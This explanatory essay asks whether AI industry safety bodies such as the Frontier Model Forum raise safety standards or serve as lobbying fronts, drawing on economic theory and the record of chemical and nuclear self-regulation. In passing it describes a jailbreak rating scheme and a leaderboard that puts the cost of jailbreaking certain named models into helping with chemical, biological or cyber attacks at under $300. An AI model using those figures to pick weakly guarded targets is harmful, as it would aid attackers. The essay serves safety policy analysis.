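# Do AI Industry Safety Bodies Raise Safety Standards or Serve as Lobbying Fronts?

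## What are industry safety bodies, and what is in dispute?

An industry safety body is an organisation that companies fund and govern, and that develops or promotes safety practices for their industry. Nuclear plant operators in the United States set one up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and chemical manufacturers started a shared safety programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The best-known example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July 2023. Its members are frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

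The forum writes guidance on how to test and secure advanced models, and its staff brief officials. Supporters think this work spreads good practice to companies that would otherwise lag, and gives governments technical knowledge they lack. Critics think it makes the members look responsible, coordinates their influence and helps to hold off laws that carry penalties.

### The Frontier Model Forum

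The Frontier Model Forum lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards for frontier AI safety and security, to advance the science of both, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe risks to the public, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Under the first mandate, the forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. Under the second, it supports the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and philanthropists fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee built a 322-question test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Under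 the third mandate, the member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance includes a voluntary scheme, released in November 2026, for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Security teams can then fix the worst ones first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the scheme to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The forum calls this version preliminary in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings,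 and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

The public record shows no change in the Frontier Model Forum's membership in 2026. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders on 20 May 2024, and the forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, shows no company joining or leaving since. Chris Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, named the same six companies in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June. The jailbreak scheme was released with statements of support from every member except Meta, but the missing statement is only weak evidence of a rift. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and all Chinese developers remain outside the forum.

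According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also have publicly acknowledged that such models pose risks, have disclosed their guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. Applicants also commit to helping fund the forum's work for at least three years.

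The forum also states that it "does not engage in lobbying". It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Its members fund it through fees and supply its directors.

The Frontier Model Forum is easy to confuse with organisations such as the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. The Partnership on AI includes universities and civil-society groups as well as companies. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, has more than 125 members and, according to MLCommons' *Our Members*, welcomes academics, nonprofits, government organisations and individuals. The forum's members are all large companies. Tech Newsday's *AI providers unite to launch Frontier Model Forum* reported that the forum planned at its launch to support both organisations, but it runs neither.

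An ordinary trade association, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents its members' commercial interests on many subjects and lobbies openly. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that raises and spends money on elections. It started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it aimed to discourage AI regulation. The forum's member companies and their executives can pursue policy goals through other channels, so a member's lobbying is not automatically the forum's. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new, separate organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

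### Terms

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. According to a February 2026 report by the Frontier Model Forum, a company usually identifies a risk, sets a threshold of capability at which the risk becomes serious, tests whether its model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if it has. All six of the Forum's members have published a framework.

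The safety floor is the least protective practice that any developer in a given group actually follows. It can stay low while the average rises, and it matters because a person who wants help with an attack can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured something close to this floor for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Grok's maker is outside the forum, but Google, which makes Gemini, helped found it, so on this one measure the floor among members was hardly better than the floor among all four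 companies.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Seven companies made such promises to the White House in July 2023, days before the forum's launch. Such commitments are still in use. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to join a voluntary programme under which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted their models for review.

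A binding rule, by contrast, is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce. The European Union, California and New York all have such rules for advanced models, and which models they cover depends partly on the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. In early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious bills before it, which would become binding only if passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none would preempt, or override, stronger state laws.

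Government testing institutes are public bodies that evaluate advanced models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which in April 2026 published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Much of what these institutes learn comes from companies' cooperation, and Meserole described the channels between many developers and CAISI as voluntary.

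### The reaction to the 2023 launch

The founders gave responsibility and coordination as reasons for the forum. In the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies creating AI have a duty to keep it safe, secure and under human control. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, argued that companies working on the most powerful models needed to "align on common ground", as quoted in Vumetric's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic Launch Frontier Model Forum to Promote Safe AI* (2023). Dallas Innovates' *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI To Launch AI Frontier Model Forum* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the forum to play a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing research.

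Meserole told Congress in 2026 that he had joined because, as models grew more powerful, the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information that only the industry had.

Critics objected to the forum at once. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'* relayed a Financial Times report in which sceptics called it a way to avoid stronger government regulation. This is a charge of forestalling, which means acting voluntarily to make a stricter law less likely. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the agenda because she thought talk of machines coming alive drew attention away from existing harms. The forum's mandates leave out most of those harms, so even fulfilling them completely would not answer her objection. Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard argued in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI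 regulators?* (2023) that the industry should look outside itself for meaningful regulation.

The forum denies that it lobbies, but Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, told Fortune that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). That is the ordinary sense of the word. US disclosure law and US tax law each define it more narrowly, so the forum's denial can be true in a legal sense even if the forum does what Fagan described.

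Fagan still thought lawmakers would approach the forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it", because a company knows how it built its system and what data it used, while a regulator looks on from outside and will always be behind. In his account, companies contribute knowledge and research money, and regulators have the power to make the rules. The danger is lax policy that the industry has all but written for itself, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Fagan thought it was up to policymakers to prevent this. Critics of the forum could accept nearly all of this and reply that policymakers who depend on the industry for information are badly placed to prevent capture.

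The dispute has continued since the launch. In September 2026, Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### What each view predicts

People who judged the forum in the summer of 2023 were guessing from motives, because it had not yet published any guidance. Its first brief came out that October. But each view also implies predictions about the forum's later record that could turn out to be false.

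If industry safety bodies raise the safety floor:

- Slower companies should adopt a practice sooner than they otherwise would. Evidence against this would be laggards that move only when a law is about to take effect, or developers outside the body that adopt the practice just as early as its members.
- Behaviour should change along with the documents. A company might postpone a release, run a test it used to skip or strengthen a weak safeguard. If frameworks multiply while the weakest model stays as easy to misuse as before, the prediction fails.

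If they are lobbying fronts:

- What a body asks of governments should track its members' commercial interests. A request for a rule that would cost the members money or freedom, when nobody was forcing it on them, would count against this.
- Binding rules should end up weaker, or arrive later, where the body is active. It would count against this if lawmakers took the body's own practices and made them compulsory at full strength.

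Much of the difficulty in testing these predictions is knowing what companies would have done otherwise. The forum counts the spread of safety frameworks among its achievements, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, and six of them are not members. Membership was evidently not necessary for publishing a framework. Comparing members with non-members does not isolate the forum's effect either, because it admits only companies that can already show some record on safety. The law may also explain the spread of frameworks. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, found five developers publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth",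 because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These weaknesses are relevant to the prediction about behaviour, though a vague policy is only indirect evidence of what a company does.

Commercial interest is also hard to isolate because it often favors the same measures as safety. The forum published a brief in February 2026 on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of the owner's terms. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the capabilities without the safeguards. It may also take customers from the forum's members. Concern for either safety or revenue alone would be enough reason to oppose the practice, so the forum's position on it is almost no evidence of its motives. Its positions on measures that would protect the public but hurt its members are more useful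 evidence.

Binding rules in Europe, California and New York do not refute the critics, who can say the rules would have been stricter or come sooner without the forum. Congress's slowness does not prove the critics right either, because bills stall for many reasons unrelated to the forum.

Both views can be true at once. A developer with a small security team could use the forum's jailbreak ratings to fix its worst weakness first, and a legislator could cite the same ratings as a reason to let the industry regulate itself. The forum might also have little of either effect, since its operating revenue was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a tiny amount compared with its members' budgets. If it does have both effects, the net result depends on what law would have passed without it. Even with better practice at six companies, minimum standards could be lower than under a statute covering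 every frontier developer. But that better practice could also supply the tests and thresholds that lawmakers need to write a workable statute.

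## How could a voluntary body raise safety, or hold it down?

Safety work takes money and time, and a company that slows down to do it may lose ground to rivals. Companies nonetheless set up bodies that ask all their members to do more of it. Economists and political scientists studied why long before the AI boom, mostly in polluting industries. Their theories suggest that a voluntary body can raise minimum safety standards if its members have reasons to hold one another to them. It can hold safety down if it attracts companies that want only the reputation, or if it removes the pressure for a stricter law.

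### Why competitors might raise a shared floor

When one company has an accident, customers, investors and regulators tend to hold it against the company's competitors too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects earlier estimates of this spillover. After one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. The founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety body described each plant licensee as "a hostage of each other licensee".

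An accident at one company can harm the others because outsiders cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) points out that if they could, a careful company would have little need of a joint programme. Buyers would pay more for its products and activists would leave it alone. Where outsiders cannot tell, all the companies share one reputation, which any of them can ruin. Governments sometimes treat companies alike for the same reason. Barnett and King give the example of the US government, which charged all chemical producers a fee for cleaning up toxic dumps because it could not work out who had filled them.

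AI developers probably share a reputation, because buyers have little way to judge how safe a complex model is. Public comparisons such as FAR.AI's jailbreak tests make it easier to judge developers separately. That gives a careful company more reason to improve on its own and less reason to work through a joint body.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its worst member. A leading company then gains little by improving safeguards that are already strong, and may do better to help the weakest company catch up. This gives it a selfish reason to share tests and methods with rivals. The same reasoning applies to the industry's minimum level of safety.

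A common standard also reduces the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all wrote under an OpenAI affiliation, described the problem as a race. Suppose several developers are building similar systems and the first to finish earns the most. If one cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others cut their testing too. They end up in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. All of them would prefer a race in which everyone kept testing, but none wants to be the only one that does. If six developers agree to spend the same month on tests, each finishes a month later without falling behind the other five.

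Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- The developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A developer that cheats does not gain much.
- They all lose heavily if everyone cheats.

An industry body could help with several of these. For instance, regular contact may build trust, and a shared test date limits how much a careful company can lose by waiting.

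The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, and if that holds in AI, there is less of a race to restrain. Drug companies also value speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together make companies in established industries bear the consequences of their failures. Self-regulation is only one of these, so the comparison with drug companies does not show that it would be enough by itself.

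A body that demands very little can still be useful if it settles how to measure a problem. *The strength of weakness* (Green, 2015) argues this for "pseudo-clubs" in climate policy, which are easy to join, have fluid membership and impose few sanctions. They can work out how to measure greenhouse gas emissions, and their undemanding terms attract many users. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme for rating jailbreaks is similar measurement work. Regulators and companies outside the forum could use it.

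Peers can also press slow members to improve. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes a sociological view in which companies in the same field learn from one another and absorb shared norms about proper conduct. It gives lack of capacity as a separate explanation for broken promises. A company, often a small one, may not have the information or managers it needs to meet its obligations, and teaching would then do more good than punishment. The review leaves open, as an empirical question, whether norms are enough to restrain a company that knows how to meet its obligations but would rather not.

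Groups that have governed themselves successfully often relied on harsher methods. Lenox mentions New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who took too much, and eleventh-century Maghribi traders who ostracised merchants for breaking their commercial code. Antitrust law stops modern companies from jointly boycotting a competitor or raising the prices it pays. A voluntary programme can therefore apply only penalties that its members have accepted, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave.

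### Free riding and adverse selection

A better industry reputation benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to earn it. Companies can therefore free ride, taking the benefit while leaving others to pay for the programme that produces it. If every company did this, no programme would exist. Lenox cites theoretical work by Segerson and Dawson that helps to explain why programmes exist anyway. Some companies will pay their share even while others free ride, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or boycotts they would face if the programme collapsed. These are likely to be the companies with the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, such as large producers whose whole business is in that industry.

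A voluntary programme can suffer from adverse selection, which means it attracts poor performers because they have the most to gain from its reputation. Lenox's studies of the US chemical industry found that dirtier companies tended to join the industry's programme. Membership can give such companies a kind of insurance, because after an accident they can point to the industry code they signed as evidence that they took care. There is also a risk of moral hazard, where even a company that joined in good faith slackens afterwards because it already has the insurance and further safety work brings it no extra reward.

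Lenox sorts companies by whether they join a programme and whether they do the work it calls for. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, laggards join without doing the work, and loners do the work without joining. Some loners stay out because they have their own system, and others because the laggards have made membership embarrassing. The six non-members of the Frontier Model Forum that have published safety frameworks look like loners, judging by those documents. Membership alone is poor evidence of how careful a developer is.

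Leaders can expel laggards if they have a way to identify them. Free riders are harder to reach because they never joined. Leaders could ask the government to impose the programme's standard on everyone, but then the programme would no longer be voluntary, and some antitrust experts suspect that leading companies use such standards to force out cheaper rivals. A government could also reward members, for example with preference in procurement, though Lenox would do this only if the programme works. Or it could publish reliable figures on each company, as the US does for toxic emissions. Outsiders could then judge companies individually, so the shared reputation that made a joint programme necessary would matter less.

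### Club theory

Club theory brings these problems together. A club good is something many people can enjoy at once but its provider can keep outsiders from using, such as a golf course or a toll road. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to voluntary programmes. Members do work that benefits the public, such as cutting pollution beyond what the law demands. In return they may use the programme's name, which improves their reputation with customers, investors and regulators. The name is a club good because all members can use it at once and non-members can't use it. The membership fee may be small, because most of the cost of belonging comes from doing the work.

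This arrangement makes free riding less attractive, since a company has to join to get the reputational benefit. But it works only if membership is a reliable sign that a company does the safety work. If nobody checks, a member can skip the work and keep the reputation, and others may notice and do the same. If outsiders then learn that membership means little, they stop rewarding it, and the honest members no longer get a reputational benefit from their work.

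Potoski and Prakash describe three "swords" against this kind of shirking: outside audits, public disclosure of information, and sanctions. These partly depend on one another. A body that never audits its members will have trouble knowing which ones to sanction, and an audit puts less pressure on a company if the results aren't made public.

Strict standards cannot replace enforcement. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* examined the rules of more than 400 programmes and found that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where the standards are strict. Programmes with audits can do better. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires third-party audits for certification. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with the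 law. Andrew King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on outside coercion, from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation.

Exclusion can be a strong sanction when membership is valuable. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, studied the New York Clearing House Association, a body of banks, and argued that self-regulation can protect a shared reputation if it includes effective sanctions and the power to exclude. A bank shut out of a clearing house loses a service it uses to settle payments. An AI developer expelled from a safety body would lose shared information and some standing, which is probably a smaller loss for a company that can afford its own security staff.

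A formal model of AI development supports the emphasis on sanctions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) simulated a short race in which companies could act safely or take risks. Punishing all risk-taking sometimes made outcomes worse for society. Outcomes were good in every scenario when companies could choose whether to make a binding safety agreement, and peers or an institution punished only those that broke it. The model does not support promises that a company can break without punishment, although the title could be read as endorsing voluntary commitments in general.

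A club must also decide how strict to be. Stricter standards achieve more with each member but require more work, which puts many companies off. Even programmes with generous rewards face this trade-off. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government-run programmes offering businesses the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members. For pollution, Potoski and Prakash suggest multiplying the number of members by the improvement each one makes. This calculation is less useful for AI misuse. A tonne of pollution avoided at one plant makes up for a tonne released at another, but an attacker can use a badly guarded model instead of a well-guarded one, so a body has to reach the weakest developer to raise the safety floor.

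Standards can also slip after a programme has earned a good reputation. Reputations change slowly, so the companies behind a programme may quietly weaken its rules and keep the public's trust for some time. Potoski and Prakash note that outsiders may be especially suspicious of industry associations for this reason. Sponsors can reassure outsiders by giving them a say in the rules, submitting the programme to outside certification, or making the rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, requires approval from three-quarters of voting members before it alters a standard. Companies, by contrast, fear that a programme will tighten its rules once they have spent too much on it to leave.

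It may therefore matter who runs the programme. Another paper titled *Green Clubs*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a model to compare sponsorship by governments, industry and environmental groups. In the model, if monitoring is perfect and the public benefits are low enough, a government that cannot control a club's size may prefer to let industry sponsor it. Severe AI accidents could harm very large numbers of people, so this case for industry sponsorship looks weak for frontier AI.

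Under club theory, the Frontier Model Forum's effect on safety depends less on the quality of its guidance than on what happens after a company joins. Its entry conditions, such as requiring a company to have published guidelines and a review process that can delay a release, offer some protection against adverse selection. But they do not specify who checks whether a member follows its guidelines, or what the member loses if it does not.

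### Forestalling

Club theory is about whether a programme changes what its members do, but a programme may also change what governments do, and companies may want it for that reason. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies could forestall a law this way. In the model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. People have to spend time and money informing themselves, organising and lobbying, so they campaign only if the law would improve on the companies' own efforts by enough to justify it. Companies can therefore prevent the law by restraining themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

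Voluntary measures that head off a law can leave the public better off than campaigning for the law would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law is worth 40 to the public and a successful campaign for it costs 30, for a net gain of 10. If companies voluntarily provide measures worth 15, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public then does not campaign and keeps 15 instead of 10. It has less protection than the law would have given, but it avoids the cost of the campaign. If the companies offered less than 10, a campaign would still be worthwhile.

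In the model, companies do more when the threat of a law grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat increased. The finding shows that companies respond to political pressure, but not that their response made up for any law it prevented.

In practice, a voluntary programme may change a law's chance of passing without deciding whether it passes. In another invented example, a law would cost industry 100 and yield 100 units of safety. A voluntary programme would cost 20 and yield 20, and the law would replace it if passed. Without the programme, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so industry's expected cost and expected safety are both 50. If the programme cuts that chance to 20%, both fall to 36, which is 20% of 100 plus 80% of 20.

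| Case | Chance of the law | Industry's expected cost | Expected safety | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law likely, no programme | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Law likely, programme yields 20 | 20% | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| Law likely, programme yields 40 | 20% | 36 | 52 | 40 |
| Law unlikely, no programme | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Law unlikely, programme yields 20 | 5% | 24 | 24 | 20 |

Critics and supporters can both cite the first two rows. Industry saves 14 and the public loses 14 units of expected safety, but the guaranteed minimum rises from 0 to 20. How much that minimum helps depends on the risk. A modest guarantee could prevent a lot of harm if most of the danger comes from developers with no safeguards at all, but 20 units may do almost nothing if a safeguard is useless until it is nearly complete.

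If the law had a 10% chance of passing and the programme cuts that to 5%, expected safety rises from 10 to 24, because the law was unlikely to pass anyway. But industry's expected cost also rises from 10 to 24, so no company would back the programme just to avoid the law. A company would need another motive, such as fear of a rival's accident.

The break-even value is the same for industry's costs and for safety. It is 100 × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q), where p is the law's chance without the programme and q its chance with it. Industry saves money if the programme costs less than this, and expected safety rises if the programme yields more. Both can happen only if the programme costs less per unit of safety than the law does. If the programme cuts the law's chance from 50% to 20%, for example, the break-even value is 37.5. A programme that costs 20 and yields 40 then lowers industry's expected cost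 from 50 to 36 and raises expected safety from 50 to 52.

The answer then depends on whether voluntary measures deliver more safety for the money than laws do. Industries often argue that they do, since a company knows its own systems and can pick the cheapest fixes. But a company would naturally make those fixes first, so a small programme can look more efficient than a demanding law simply because it stops before the expensive ones.

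The calculation also assumes that the programme reduced the law's chance of passing, but the political difficulty may have come first. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, showed that governments may offer weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a stronger policy impossible. A programme may also delay a law rather than prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* found, in a model of companies, activists and regulators, that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. In models of regulatory capture, companies weaken the law's content as well as reduce its chance of passing.

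The favourable result of Maxwell and colleagues depends on the public knowing what a programme achieves. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly argues that the benefits of crowding out a law may be smaller than those of regulation, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort. Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of this. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary efforts by companies and asked again. Modest efforts reduced support for the strict rules in all three groups.

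Support for regulation depended more on the share of companies taking part than on how much they did. In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), a summary of the work for Stanford's business school, supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry joined an undemanding programme, and 4% when it joined a demanding one. These results came from responses to hypothetical environmental programmes, and real legislation faces many other obstacles. Still, they point to a trade-off for AI. A body that included every frontier developer would have the best chance of raising minimum safety standards, but it would also do the most to weaken support for a law, even if it required little of its members.

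Laws can fail too, so the 100 units in the worked example are not guaranteed either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) modelled two companies, one that builds a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. When a rule set a low minimum for the second company alone, the first sometimes cut its own safety work, and the finished product was less safe than with no rule. Better-placed minimums made the product safer and left both companies better off, because each could count on the other to do its share. Companies in that position would want the regulation and might ask for it. A developer's call for a binding rule can therefore serve both its own interests and safety, depending on how high the minimum is and which companies it covers.

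## What happened when chemical and nuclear companies policed themselves?

American chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators both set up safety programmes after accidents that damaged trust in their whole industry. Economists have been able to test the chemical programme, Responsible Care, because US factories report their toxic emissions and serious accidents. Its members cut pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents in the early years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a much better reputation. It inspects its members, and if a company ignores it, a public regulator can close that company's reactors. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO.

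### Pollution under Responsible Care

A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Industry polls found that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. One of its board members described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and a scheme to save office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress each year.

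King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used a federal database of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

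Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, made mostly chemicals or polluted more than predicted. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement.

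The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme helped reduce pollution, though not in the way its sponsors advertised. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the industry's improvement.

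Comparing members with non-members can make the programme look worse than it is, because companies may join when they find pollution hard to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect the pollution being studied. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it has to do some of the work anyway, but those rules do not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's later emissions are therefore a fairer test of membership's effect.

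Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they measured pollution per employee and found no change on average, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9%. Neither the draft nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

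### Accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on safety. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership of the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. For accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 85.9%.

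In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The favourable result depends on a statistical estimate that members' plants were so hazardous that they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The main effects were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents, but the 69% figure is weakly supported.

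The pollution and accident findings can both be right, because companies had different reasons to act on each. Preventing accidents reduced insurance and liability costs, and a company could make progress fairly cheaply by getting its managers to pay attention. Chief executives had to sign annual safety reports, and leading companies pressed those lagging behind at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution often meant buying equipment or redesigning a production process, and it brought little financial return because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. A voluntary programme seems to work best where its members already have a reason to do what it asks and mainly need prompting.

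Even the reduction in accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. If the rest of the industry caught up, the programme may have helped non-members too, and that benefit would not show up in a comparison of the two groups.

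### Certification and expulsion

Responsible Care eventually added outside checks. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the association announced mandatory certification by independent auditors in 2002, launched it in 2005 and required all members to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business, a federal report found that King and Lenox's research had a direct role in the programme's reform.

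Certification made no measurable difference. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants, 821 in all, before and after the change and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Studies like these could miss a small benefit, but they give little reason to think that audits alone would repair the programme.

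A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks, not whether it met a particular level of emissions. The voluntary code also had less left to add, because the share of the original Responsible Care activities covered by government rules rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. Responsible Care may have delayed binding rules, but it did not prevent them.

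Expulsion may matter more than certification. Lenox describes a 2003 study that he and Jennifer Nash published on four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting companies tended to join at least one programme, which is the adverse selection that club theory predicts, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox rightly presents the connection as speculation, since four programmes can differ in many other ways.

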